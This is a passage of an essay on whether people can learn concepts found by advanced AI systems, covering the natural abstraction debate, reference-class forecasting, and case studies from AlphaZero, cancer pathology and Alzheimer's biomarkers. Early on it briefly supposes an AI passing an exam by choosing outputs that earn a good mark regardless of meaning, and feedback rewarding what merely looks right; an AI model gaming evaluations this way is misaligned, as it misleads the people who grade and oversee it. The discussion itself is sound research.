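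A system with better concepts than ours could still use ours. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) compares such a system to a graduate physicist, who can still answer a mechanics question without bringing in relativity or quantum effects.

Another comment there offers a counterexample, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its simulation contains people, but it never reasons in terms of people. It could pass an exam by working out which sounds from its speaker would lead to a good mark, without considering what the questions mean. The commenter was playing devil's advocate and did not expect real systems to work like this. It would take too much computation, for one thing. A system with limited resources needs shortcuts, and the concepts people think with are very good shortcuts for predicting what they will say.

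### What human concepts leave out

A system can have human concepts without relying on them. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) illustrates this with trees. People have some procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and a system that predicts people will model that procedure. But the procedure can go wrong, since someone who knows too little biology may accept a good fake. To predict what that person says, the system needs the concept "looks like a tree to this person", and it may not need the concept "is a tree".

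The essay imagines a superhuman system, most of which predicts the world in whatever terms work best, while a smaller part predicts people in human terms. It would pass every test of whether it has the human concept "tree". But its superhuman ability would lie in the larger part, and training might never have connected the two parts. Human feedback would not force a connection either, because people reward whatever looks right to them. If someone replaced a tree with a convincing papier-mâché copy, people would give the same feedback.

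Asking the system for the real answer isn't enough either. The essay compares the situation to a room containing a person and a computer that simulates every molecule. Even if you make it perfectly clear that you want to know what is really happening, the person still has to make sense of the simulation.

This is a serious problem for the argument from language. Suppose a general system can tell men's retinas from women's as well as the Google network. When asked how it does this, it repeats Delavari and colleagues' finding that men's eyes have more and longer blood vessels. That answer is clear, correct and in familiar terms, but it may have little to do with the cue the system uses. The prediction test would expose any mismatch but would not supply a better answer.

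*Some thoughts on human abstractions* does leave room for hope. If some concepts really are universal, the system's best model of the world may contain "really a tree", or something close to it, in which case the translation would be short. The essay also relays an argument that an honest translation should not take much information to specify. A system that reports the truth and one that reports what people would believe give different answers to questions that people get wrong. Correct answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions of this kind could single out one candidate in a million. But people would need to know those answers, and a short specification can still take an enormous amount of computation to satisfy. According to the essay, the gap between a system's concepts and ours will probably widen as the system becomes more capable.

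### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, has called the thoughts of AI systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tries to find the one difference in belief that explains most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

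Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a faithful translation into a strong AI system's terms, and the translation is not very long. If the hypothesis fails badly, nobody can reliably express instructions or values in the system's terms, and he would consider a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable. Even then, he expects translations to exist but be very long, so people would need great precision to get one right. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct on this point.

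Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than the phrase about staggering alienness. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because electrons are part of the world that any good predictor has to deal with. He expects larger differences in concepts about what the system can do, and much larger ones in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, a system that never experiences anything like effort might have no notion of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He regards human values as heavily reflective too. He also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether current training methods can point a system at an intended goal, even when a translation exists. Wentworth doubts that they disagree there, because he does not expect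 training to manage it either.

On Yudkowsky's ordering, narrow scientific predictors are the favourable case because they only predict, so they don't need concepts about their own actions or themselves. Even a good understanding of them would tell us little about the concepts a general system uses to plan. The two men are much closer on what a system might learn about proteins or particles, although Yudkowsky's example, the electron, is a concept physicists already had.

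Wentworth returned to "easy to understand" a year and a half later. He thought an AI system obviously would not use the concept internally as a person does. He was not confident, but thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any system that has to predict people. A system that explained its discoveries would need only this second concept, since it has to predict what its students find easy.

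## The case that the record cannot support a forecast by itself

Both arguments so far start from the success rate for scientific predictors and adjust it up or down. On a third view, nobody has given a good reason to start from that rate.

### One system, many reference classes

Any single case belongs to many classes at once, and their success rates usually differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid to get in. Ten spectators were boy scouts, and nine of them paid. Three were Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent going by all spectators, 10 percent going by scouts and 33 percent going by Canadians. (In fact the numbers together settle the matter. Nine scouts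 and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only ten people paid, so someone who paid was both, and that can only be Alfred. Real classes seldom overlap so conveniently.)

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects more than accounts that define probability as a frequency. Other accounts face versions of it too, unless they are too uninformative to guide anyone's reasoning. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that Alfred has one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian. He concedes that this leaves open which probability to act on.

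A future general system that surpasses people would belong to several classes that already have a track record. It would be an opaque predictor, like the retinal network, and that class has a mixed record. If it can also play games, it belongs with AlphaZero, whose network encoded many human concepts and from which four grandmasters learned new ones. If it learned from text, it belongs with today's language models, which can at least answer questions about themselves. To the scientists who receive its results, it would resemble a rival school with a strange new theory. Trained people have nearly always been able to learn such theories, though humans devised all of those theories.

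These classes support very different forecasts, and each leaves out something that another includes, so people who disagree can keep proposing classes indefinitely. The essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this "reference class tennis". Its example is an argument over whether AI will transform the world. One side chose a class of predictions with an alleged success rate of 0 percent. The economist Robin Hanson instead grouped AI with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought a sudden jump in growth rates, and so reached a very different prediction.

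A forecaster also cannot just choose the reference class that most resembles the new case, because judging resemblance requires a theory of which features matter. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of COVID-19. In March 2020, the obvious class was the new infectious diseases of the previous decade, but it was badly misleading, and finding a better one required a model of how the disease spread. Similarly, someone who compares general AI systems with retinal networks has already assumed that opacity matters more than the ability to talk.

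### Many forecasts instead of one

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem eases for anyone who makes many predictions. For example, a hospital might have two methods of predicting readmission that both look sound but give one large group of patients different average risks, 40 percent and 20 percent. Whatever share of the group is readmitted, at least one method must be off by ten points or more. The hospital can find out which, correct it, and look for the next group on which the methods disagree. Each correction lowers a method's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and by then the two methods rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that a hospital with reasonably good methods would need data on roughly 34,000 cases to get them to agree within five percentage points for 95 percent of patients.

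Whether people will understand superhuman concepts is a single forecast, so this procedure can't settle it. One could break it into thousands of smaller questions, each asking whether people will pass Kim and colleagues' prediction test on a particular concept. A forecaster who relies on evidence from chess and one who relies on evidence from retinas could then resolve their differences as the hospital does. But the theorem assumes the data come from the population the forecasts are about, which here is the concepts of systems that don't exist yet.

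### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists often have to reason from a population they can study to one they can't. They test chemicals on rats to learn what the chemicals do to people, or try out a welfare programme in one town before introducing it in another. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book for its relevance to research on language models.

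The simplest approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. As Trott points out, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the new case, because they then have the fewest reasons to object. A more careful researcher would first check that the two cases work in the same way. But to check this for a chemical tested on rats, the researcher would have to know how it acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

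Any forecast from scientific predictors risks the same circularity. Researchers would use a retinal network to estimate how far people can understand a general system's concepts. But to know that the two sets of concepts are alike in the ways that affect translation, they would already need to know a good deal about the general system's concepts, including how far people can understand them.

Steel's solution is to compare only the steps at which a difference would change the answer. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically run the experiment on people. People who had eaten contaminated food did get more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was much the same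 in all of them. In the second, mice broke down the dangerous product very effectively, but rats and people did not, so it attached to their DNA and caused mutations. The rat was therefore the better guide, and the researchers found this out without tracing the whole process in people.

Human cells had more of the poison attached to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as large as the effect in rats. Trott cautions that this difference might have arisen because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats.

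### Comparing steps before the system exists

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method works as well for predictions. With aflatoxins, people had already eaten the poison and some had already developed cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Forecasting is harder, and Khosrowi's example is a plan to give out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them. Elsewhere the nets reduced malaria because people hung them over their beds, but some communities have used them for fishing. Existing data on malaria in the new region cannot show what people there would do with a net.

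A forecast about superhuman systems is this second kind. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately. For instance, researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask local people how they would use a free net, though their answers may be inaccurate.

Translation has separable parts too. Researchers have to locate a concept, put it into words and teach it, and then people have to apply it. People do this last step in their heads, whatever kind of system the concept comes from. Steel recommends comparing cases at a late step like this one, which every earlier influence has to pass through. Researchers can also study this step now. They could invent rules made up of five, 50 or 500 weak cues, teach them as well as anyone knows how, and see how long the rules can get before people can't apply them. That limit would also hold for a superhuman system's concepts,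 at least for people working without aids, but the experiment would not show how many of those concepts exceed it.

Even a sound comparison can become outdated if a new technology changes the conditions the old result depended on. Steel describes a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Everyone gained at first. But growing two crops required a quick harvest, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and the landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them workers. An accurate study of the village before the project would have been a poor guide afterwards. General systems could likewise change who does the explaining. They might take over most of the work that several human teams did for the retina, or they might be so useful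 without explanations that people stop asking for them.

### Loose appeals to the outside view

Forecasters often call reasoning from a reference class the "outside view", because it ignores the details of the case at hand. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that the term now also covers trend lines, deference to experts, priors drawn from intuition, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class. The rest benefit from a good reputation that forecasters earned by using reference classes.

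Kokotajlo separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, comparing scientific predictors to superhuman general systems is an analogy, because several teams have worked on only a few of the predictors, and the new case differs from all of them in at least the four ways already described. He does not object to analogies, but wants people to call them analogies.

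Kokotajlo also criticises two common habits in arguments about AI. One is averaging several estimates with weights chosen by feel. The other is noticing a bias and "bumping" the estimate away from it, again by feel, without looking for biases that point the other way. He allows that a bump may be reasonable, but the research showing that reference classes improve forecasts does not support it. A later reviewer of the essay thought the ban on the term "outside view" was too absolute and still found the distinction between outside and inside views useful. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version sensible but stood by his own.

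### Discount and shift in numbers

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see the difference between discounting past cases and shifting a forecast. In this example, scientists have tried to explain 20 predictors and succeeded with 12. A forecaster starts with a uniform prior, treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before seeing any cases. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so the chance of success in the next similar case is (12 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 13/22, or 0.59.

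Now the forecaster decides that predictors are only a weak guide to general systems, and counts each predictor as a fifth of a case. The 12 successes become 2.4 and the 20 cases become four. The forecast barely changes, to (2.4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.57, but the forecaster is much less sure of it. The standard deviation of the success rate, which measures this uncertainty, rises from 0.10 to 0.19.

The forecast fell slightly because the prior was 0.50. Two other forecasters might start from 0.20 and 0.80, as if the first had already seen one success in five cases and the second had seen four.

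| Forecast before seeing any cases | With 12 of 20 at full weight | With 12 of 20 at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The same discount lowers the pessimist's forecast and raises the optimist's, so it is not by itself a reason to expect translation to be harder or easier than the record suggests.

Any shift in the forecast needs a reason to move it up or down. Lost vocabulary would lower the forecast, and the chance to ask the system questions would raise it. One way to combine these effects is to add them in log-odds. A forecast of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Adding to this number multiplies the odds, and subtracting from it divides them, so the probability always stays between 0 and 1.

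If lost vocabulary is worth −1.5 and language +1.0, the odds are divided by 4.5 and multiplied by 2.7, and the forecast falls from 0.60 to 0.48. If lost vocabulary is worth −1.0 and language +1.5, the forecast rises to 0.71. Two people could therefore agree about everything in the two preceding sections, including the direction of each effect, and still make forecasts on opposite sides of 0.60. If the size of each effect could range from 0.5 to 2.0, the forecast could range from 0.25 to 0.87.

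Nobody has measured the sizes of these effects, so for now anyone who picks them is making the kind of bump Kokotajlo warns about. Adding the two effects also assumes that they act separately, which may be wrong. A system's ability to talk probably helps most where there are words for what it has found. If so, losing the vocabulary would also reduce the benefit of language.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

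Many people who study the inside of models start from a general belief that people can understand what is there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this belief as a conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and no amount of effort, translation or good explanation would let people understand it. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it, depends on few important concepts being alien.

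Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligences, given enough time, good explanations, and tools for memory and thought. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Both apply to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", a phrase that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The principle is based on an analogy with computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds are similarly universal and can explain whatever any other mind in their class can.

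Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, but they call its weak form "load-bearing" for interpretability research, meaning that the research has to assume it. A count of explained predictors can't establish that assumption. With a uniform prior, a perfect record of 20 successes in 20 attempts would put the chance of success in the next similar case at 21/22, or about 95 percent. But the chance that the next 1,000 would all succeed would be only 21/1,021, or about 2 percent, so even a perfect record would be poor evidence for a claim about "everything".

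It would be good evidence for "most", as long as the new systems were in the same class as the old ones. That condition raises the reference class problem again, and here nobody has defined the class. Failures would not refute the principle either, because if a network has gone unexplained for ten years, a defender of the strong form can say that ten years was not enough.

### What weak evidence can still do

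In 2005, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that no past situations were similar enough to use in forecasting when AI would arrive. He thought such a forecast needed data that were nearly independent draws from the same distribution. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that people can make useful comparisons without meeting that standard. He proposed a reference class for Yudkowsky's own position, consisting of the occasions when someone predicted an event and said nothing else was similar to it.

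The invented numbers partly support Hanson. At a weight of 0.2, a record of 18 successes in 20 would have moved the forecast from 0.50 to 0.77, and a record of two in 20 would have moved it to 0.23. Even heavily discounted cases can move a forecast a good deal if nearly all of them came out the same way. The record of 12 in 20 moved it so little mainly because it was close to an even split.

Some claims can be tested without a success rate. Grandmasters have learned concepts from AlphaZero, which refutes the claim that people can never learn a concept from a system that outplays them. The top-quark network similarly counts against the claim that motivated experts with a mature vocabulary will always find the whole explanation quickly.

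### Forecasts for separate domains

A forecaster could also make separate forecasts for different domains instead of a single one. A system that plans a railway has to produce stations and timetables that passengers can follow, so being understandable is part of its task. A system that designs a drug against ageing doesn't need to be understandable, because the drug works whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning behind it. Scientific predictors are a fairly close comparison for a system that studies proteins, but they are hardly comparable to one that negotiates contracts.

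But narrower classes contain fewer cases. Roth and Tolbert describe an insurer estimating the chance that a customer will die within a year. Grouping her with everyone ignores her age and health, but a group of people identical to her in every way would be empty. If the 20 invented predictors fell into five domains of four, a domain with three successes would have a forecast of 0.67 under the uniform prior. Counting one of those three as a failure would lower the forecast to 0.50, and the retinal classifier could be counted either way.

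## How much existing vocabulary and expert effort did for the explained cases

Nobody has measured how much existing vocabulary helps people understand a model's concepts, but the explained cases give some idea. If it helps a lot, scientists should have made more progress in fields that already had many terms for what a model might pick up. Of the fields where researchers have tried to understand a model's concepts, chess probably has the richest vocabulary, followed by pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Researchers had fewer terms for patterns in blood DNA and in the less-studied parts of genomes, and fewest for subtle differences between cells under a microscope.

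### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess players have names for openings, sacrifices, weaknesses and types of plan, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that the program's network encodes many of these concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack, so they started from the program's choices instead of a list of chess terms.

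Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and comes to prefer some of them. For each position, the researchers took the line that it preferred and several lines that it rated worse, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the list after t moves of a worse one. The concept is the vector v that solves:

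minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires at least as much of it in the better line as in the worse one at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it tends to leave only a few activations in the concept. The inequality also needs some margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move, in order to favour advanced concepts.

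This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar concepts or applied to only one position. The researchers then tested whether they could teach each candidate to another network. They collected more positions that fit the candidate and chose as the student the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in less than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

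A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept vector from patterns of activation typical of grandmasters' games, and from the same number of patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

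The novelty filter finds what is missing from human games, so it may pick out ideas that players understand but rarely get to use. Activations from AlphaZero's games spanned only slightly more dimensions than those from human games (8,269 against 7,857 in one late layer). If the number of dimensions is even a rough guide to the number of concepts, AlphaZero's games do not contain many more concepts than human games do.

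Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. A longer 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without any verbal explanation or sign of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

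| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mix of results. Even so, chance alone would seldom produce a gain this large.

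The cause of the gain is less clear. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, or after a lesson on unrelated positions. The grandmasters may just have learned that these puzzles had surprising answers and looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters routinely search for non-obvious ideas. The scores could also understate what the players learned. According to the paper's 2023 version, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second test but chose another.

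### What the chess filters leave out

The 13 concepts had already passed a test of whether a network could learn them, so the grandmasters' success does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Eight successes in 13 is 62 percent, but counting every candidate that the filters removed as a failure would lower the figure to about 1 percent. Neither is a sensible estimate, because the discarded candidates probably included noise and concepts that players already had. Schut and colleagues also link the 97.6 percent to the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't a count of concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

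A network and a person may also differ in which concepts they learn easily, so the filter could have removed concepts that a grandmaster would have understood immediately and kept some that no grandmaster could learn.

The concepts that grandmasters did learn were hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces and restrict the opponent, but they admit that it isn't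 obvious what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The players got somewhat better at predicting AlphaZero's moves and at using the concept without an exact description of it. Existing vocabulary still helped, because someone who understands pawn weaknesses and queen sacrifices can work out a lot from a line of moves. But it sometimes hindered them. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than human players do, and the 2023 version describes a concept about giving up material to gain space. In the second test, one grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could then try to hold on to an extra pawn.

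Schut and colleagues also designed their study around expertise. They chose players from the top 0.004 percent of those with international rankings because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn what lies just beyond it. They did not test weaker players, so nobody knows whether such expertise was necessary.

### A tumour pattern that pathologists learned to score

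Doctors judge the outlook for someone with colorectal cancer partly by how deep the tumour has grown, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and how abnormal its cells look. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model that predicts survival from slides of the tumour. They used 3,652 cases from an Austrian archive, without specifying which patterns the model should use. On two further sets of 1,239 and 738 cases, it reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 for predicting whether the patient would die of the disease within five years.

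The standard clinical measures explained only 18 percent of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used a second network, which measures image similarity, to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73 percent of the variation in one set of cases and 80 percent in the other. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60 percent.

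Three pathologists reviewed the ten groups and could describe them all in ordinary terms, such as "low-grade tumor with tubule formation". The terms were familiar, even though the standard measures had missed most of what the model was responding to. (One description began "out of focus regions", so some of the model's scores may have depended on the quality of the image.)

The group with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature in each patient's slides, as measured by a computer, predicted survival on its own with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as well as the whole model. People could also learn to recognise it. On a test of 200 patches, two pathologists were right 87 and 90.5 percent of the time, and three non-pathologists scored between 90 and 95.5 percent.

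Recognising a pattern in a small patch is easier than judging a whole case. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whole-case judgement on 258 cases from an Italian hospital. Two pathologists studied example images, discussed them and practised on other cases. They then examined the glass slides with an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and rated the pattern as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

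After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread pattern died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts of the pattern made no clear difference. The pathologists independently gave the same rating in 72 percent of cases, and agreed on whether the pattern was widespread in 90 percent. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pathologists often agree less about established signs, such as whether the tumour has entered small vessels.

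This is the clearest case so far of people using a pattern that researchers found with a model's help. People could describe the pattern in a few words, recognise it reliably and get information from it that the cancer's stage did not provide. But the 200 groups came from the second network, not from inside the survival model, so the pattern may only partly match whatever concept the survival model uses.

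### The same pattern without the model

Another group of pathologists had meanwhile described almost the same feature without using a model. They looked for places at the edge of a tumour where cancer cells touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. They called these places SARIFA ("stroma areactive invasion front areas") and found that patients whose tumours had them did worse.

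Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the tumour-adipose feature with SARIFA. Of 175 published patches showing the feature, 117 met the definition of SARIFA, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 patches without the feature did. In the mismatched patches, a little tissue separated the tumour from the fat, only mucus touched the fat, or inflamed tissue or nerve cells resembled cancer.

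SARIFA, the narrower human concept, may be better than the networks' tumour-adipose feature. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 cancers without SARIFA and found the feature in 45. These patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93, which suggests that direct contact causes most of the harm. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The concepts may differ because a pathologist can check whether one cell touches another, whereas each patch that the networks processed contained several hundred cells.

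*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients from four cohorts, also found more direct contact between tumour and fat in the high-risk group. High risk scores were associated with many familiar warning signs.

The overlap with SARIFA makes the pattern more likely to reflect something real about the disease. But it also means that pathologists could evidently have found this concept without a model, so their ability to learn it is weak evidence about whether people can understand superhuman concepts that they would never have found alone.

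### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Earlier research had focused on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. The 2024 review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* singled out methylation as particularly promising.

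Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, reports a different result for Pleiades in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026). Its researchers used probes to show that the model's activity encoded both methylation and the length of each fragment. Probes cannot show which of these the disease classifier relied on, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

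They then tried to replace the large model with a simple formula that combined 11 of 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different parts of the genome. They chose the 11 using data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested the formula on 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements in the formula | AUC on the 25 people | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
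| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length performed best of the three, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could change with another 25 people. The formula that combined all three did no better than guessing on a separate Parkinson's disease dataset (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect general nervous system damage.

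These are the companies' own results, and both have a commercial interest in them. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer and says the biomarkers are still undergoing experimental validation. Goodfire also cautions that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

It is also unclear how much of the full model's performance the explanation captures. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades had an 89 percent "success rate" in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. That figure covers two diseases and is not an AUC, so it cannot be compared with the formula's AUC of 0.78.

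Existing biology provided an excellent reference point for interpreting the model's representation of length, which is measured in base pairs, the units of DNA. Biologists already knew that some lengths are common because DNA winds around protein spools, which protect it when a cell breaks down. About 147 base pairs fit around the core of a spool, or about 167 including the short linking stretch. Goodfire found that the model's internal representation of length changed shape near these two values.

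Cancer researchers had studied the length of cell-free DNA fragments for years. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) calls fragment length one of the most comprehensively studied characteristics of this DNA, and notes that fragments from tumours are generally shorter. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020) had examined it in a condition that affects the brain, and a 2025 review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, discussed fragment patterns in neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire found a new use for a known measurement, though it may be right that nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's.

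The researchers could interpret the nine features because they could compare them with length. If the features had tracked a property nobody had thought to measure, the researchers would have located them with the same tools but been unable to explain them.

### Genomes and images of cells

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all the major branches of life. Its developers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model that match the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Other features match sites where proteins bind to control genes, elements of protein structure, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists had already annotated many examples of each, so the developers could check the features against existing records.

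A list of matches is not enough to calculate a success rate, which also requires knowing how many features matched nothing and what those features do. A feature that responds to an unannotated stretch of DNA might mark something undiscovered or might be meaningless, and we cannot tell which from the existing annotations.

Images of cells are harder still, because nobody has a full list of the visual differences a model might learn from them. Researchers have applied dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to models trained on such images. They first used images of control cells to rescale the models' activity, which reduces the influence of ordinary variation between cells. The method then recovered features that correspond to cell types, particular genetic changes, and subtle changes in the cells' appearance.

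The anchors here came from the experiment. The researchers knew which cells they had photographed and which genes had been altered, so they could match features to those records without first having a word for how the cells looked. The retinal studies used patients' recorded sex in the same way. Such a match can show what a feature correlates with without showing what it responds to in the image. On the four grades of legibility, the match locates the concept but only partly describes it. Showing that people could use the concept would require teaching them to sort new images by it.

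### Familiar parts and new concepts

Most of these discoveries were new combinations or new uses of existing knowledge. Pathologists already knew about tumour cells and fat, and biologists could already measure the length of a DNA fragment. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. The cases are therefore much better evidence that people can learn unfamiliar combinations than that they can learn something with no familiar parts.

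This objection is weaker than it first appears, because most new human concepts are also made from older ones, as entropy was from heat and temperature. Schut and colleagues add that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already have meanings. A concept could be quite new and still look like a mixture of old ones once it is explained.

How many parts a concept has and how they fit together may matter more than whether the parts are familiar. "Tumour cells next to fat" has two parts and one relation between them. The Alzheimer's formula has 11 parts, each with its own weight. People can understand what it measures but would use a computer to apply it. Schut and colleagues could not reduce the bishop and queen moves to a short rule, though a grandmaster seems to have learned something from examples.

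### Whether success falls as vocabulary thins

The cases do seem to follow the expected order:

| Field | Main anchors | What people achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Known plans, weaknesses and sacrifices | Four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's moves more often, without an exact description |
| Colorectal cancer | Tumour cells and fat | Pathologists described the pattern, and their ratings predicted survival |
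| Alzheimer's | Fragment length | Researchers described the signal and built a simple formula from it |
| Genomes | Existing annotations | Researchers matched some features to known elements |
| Images of cells | Records of cell types and altered genes | Researchers matched some features to the records |

But nobody seems to have tried to teach people the concepts in the last three rows, which may be why those concepts have lower grades. Researchers may also be more likely to try teaching a concept when they already have words for it, which would make vocabulary look more important than it is.

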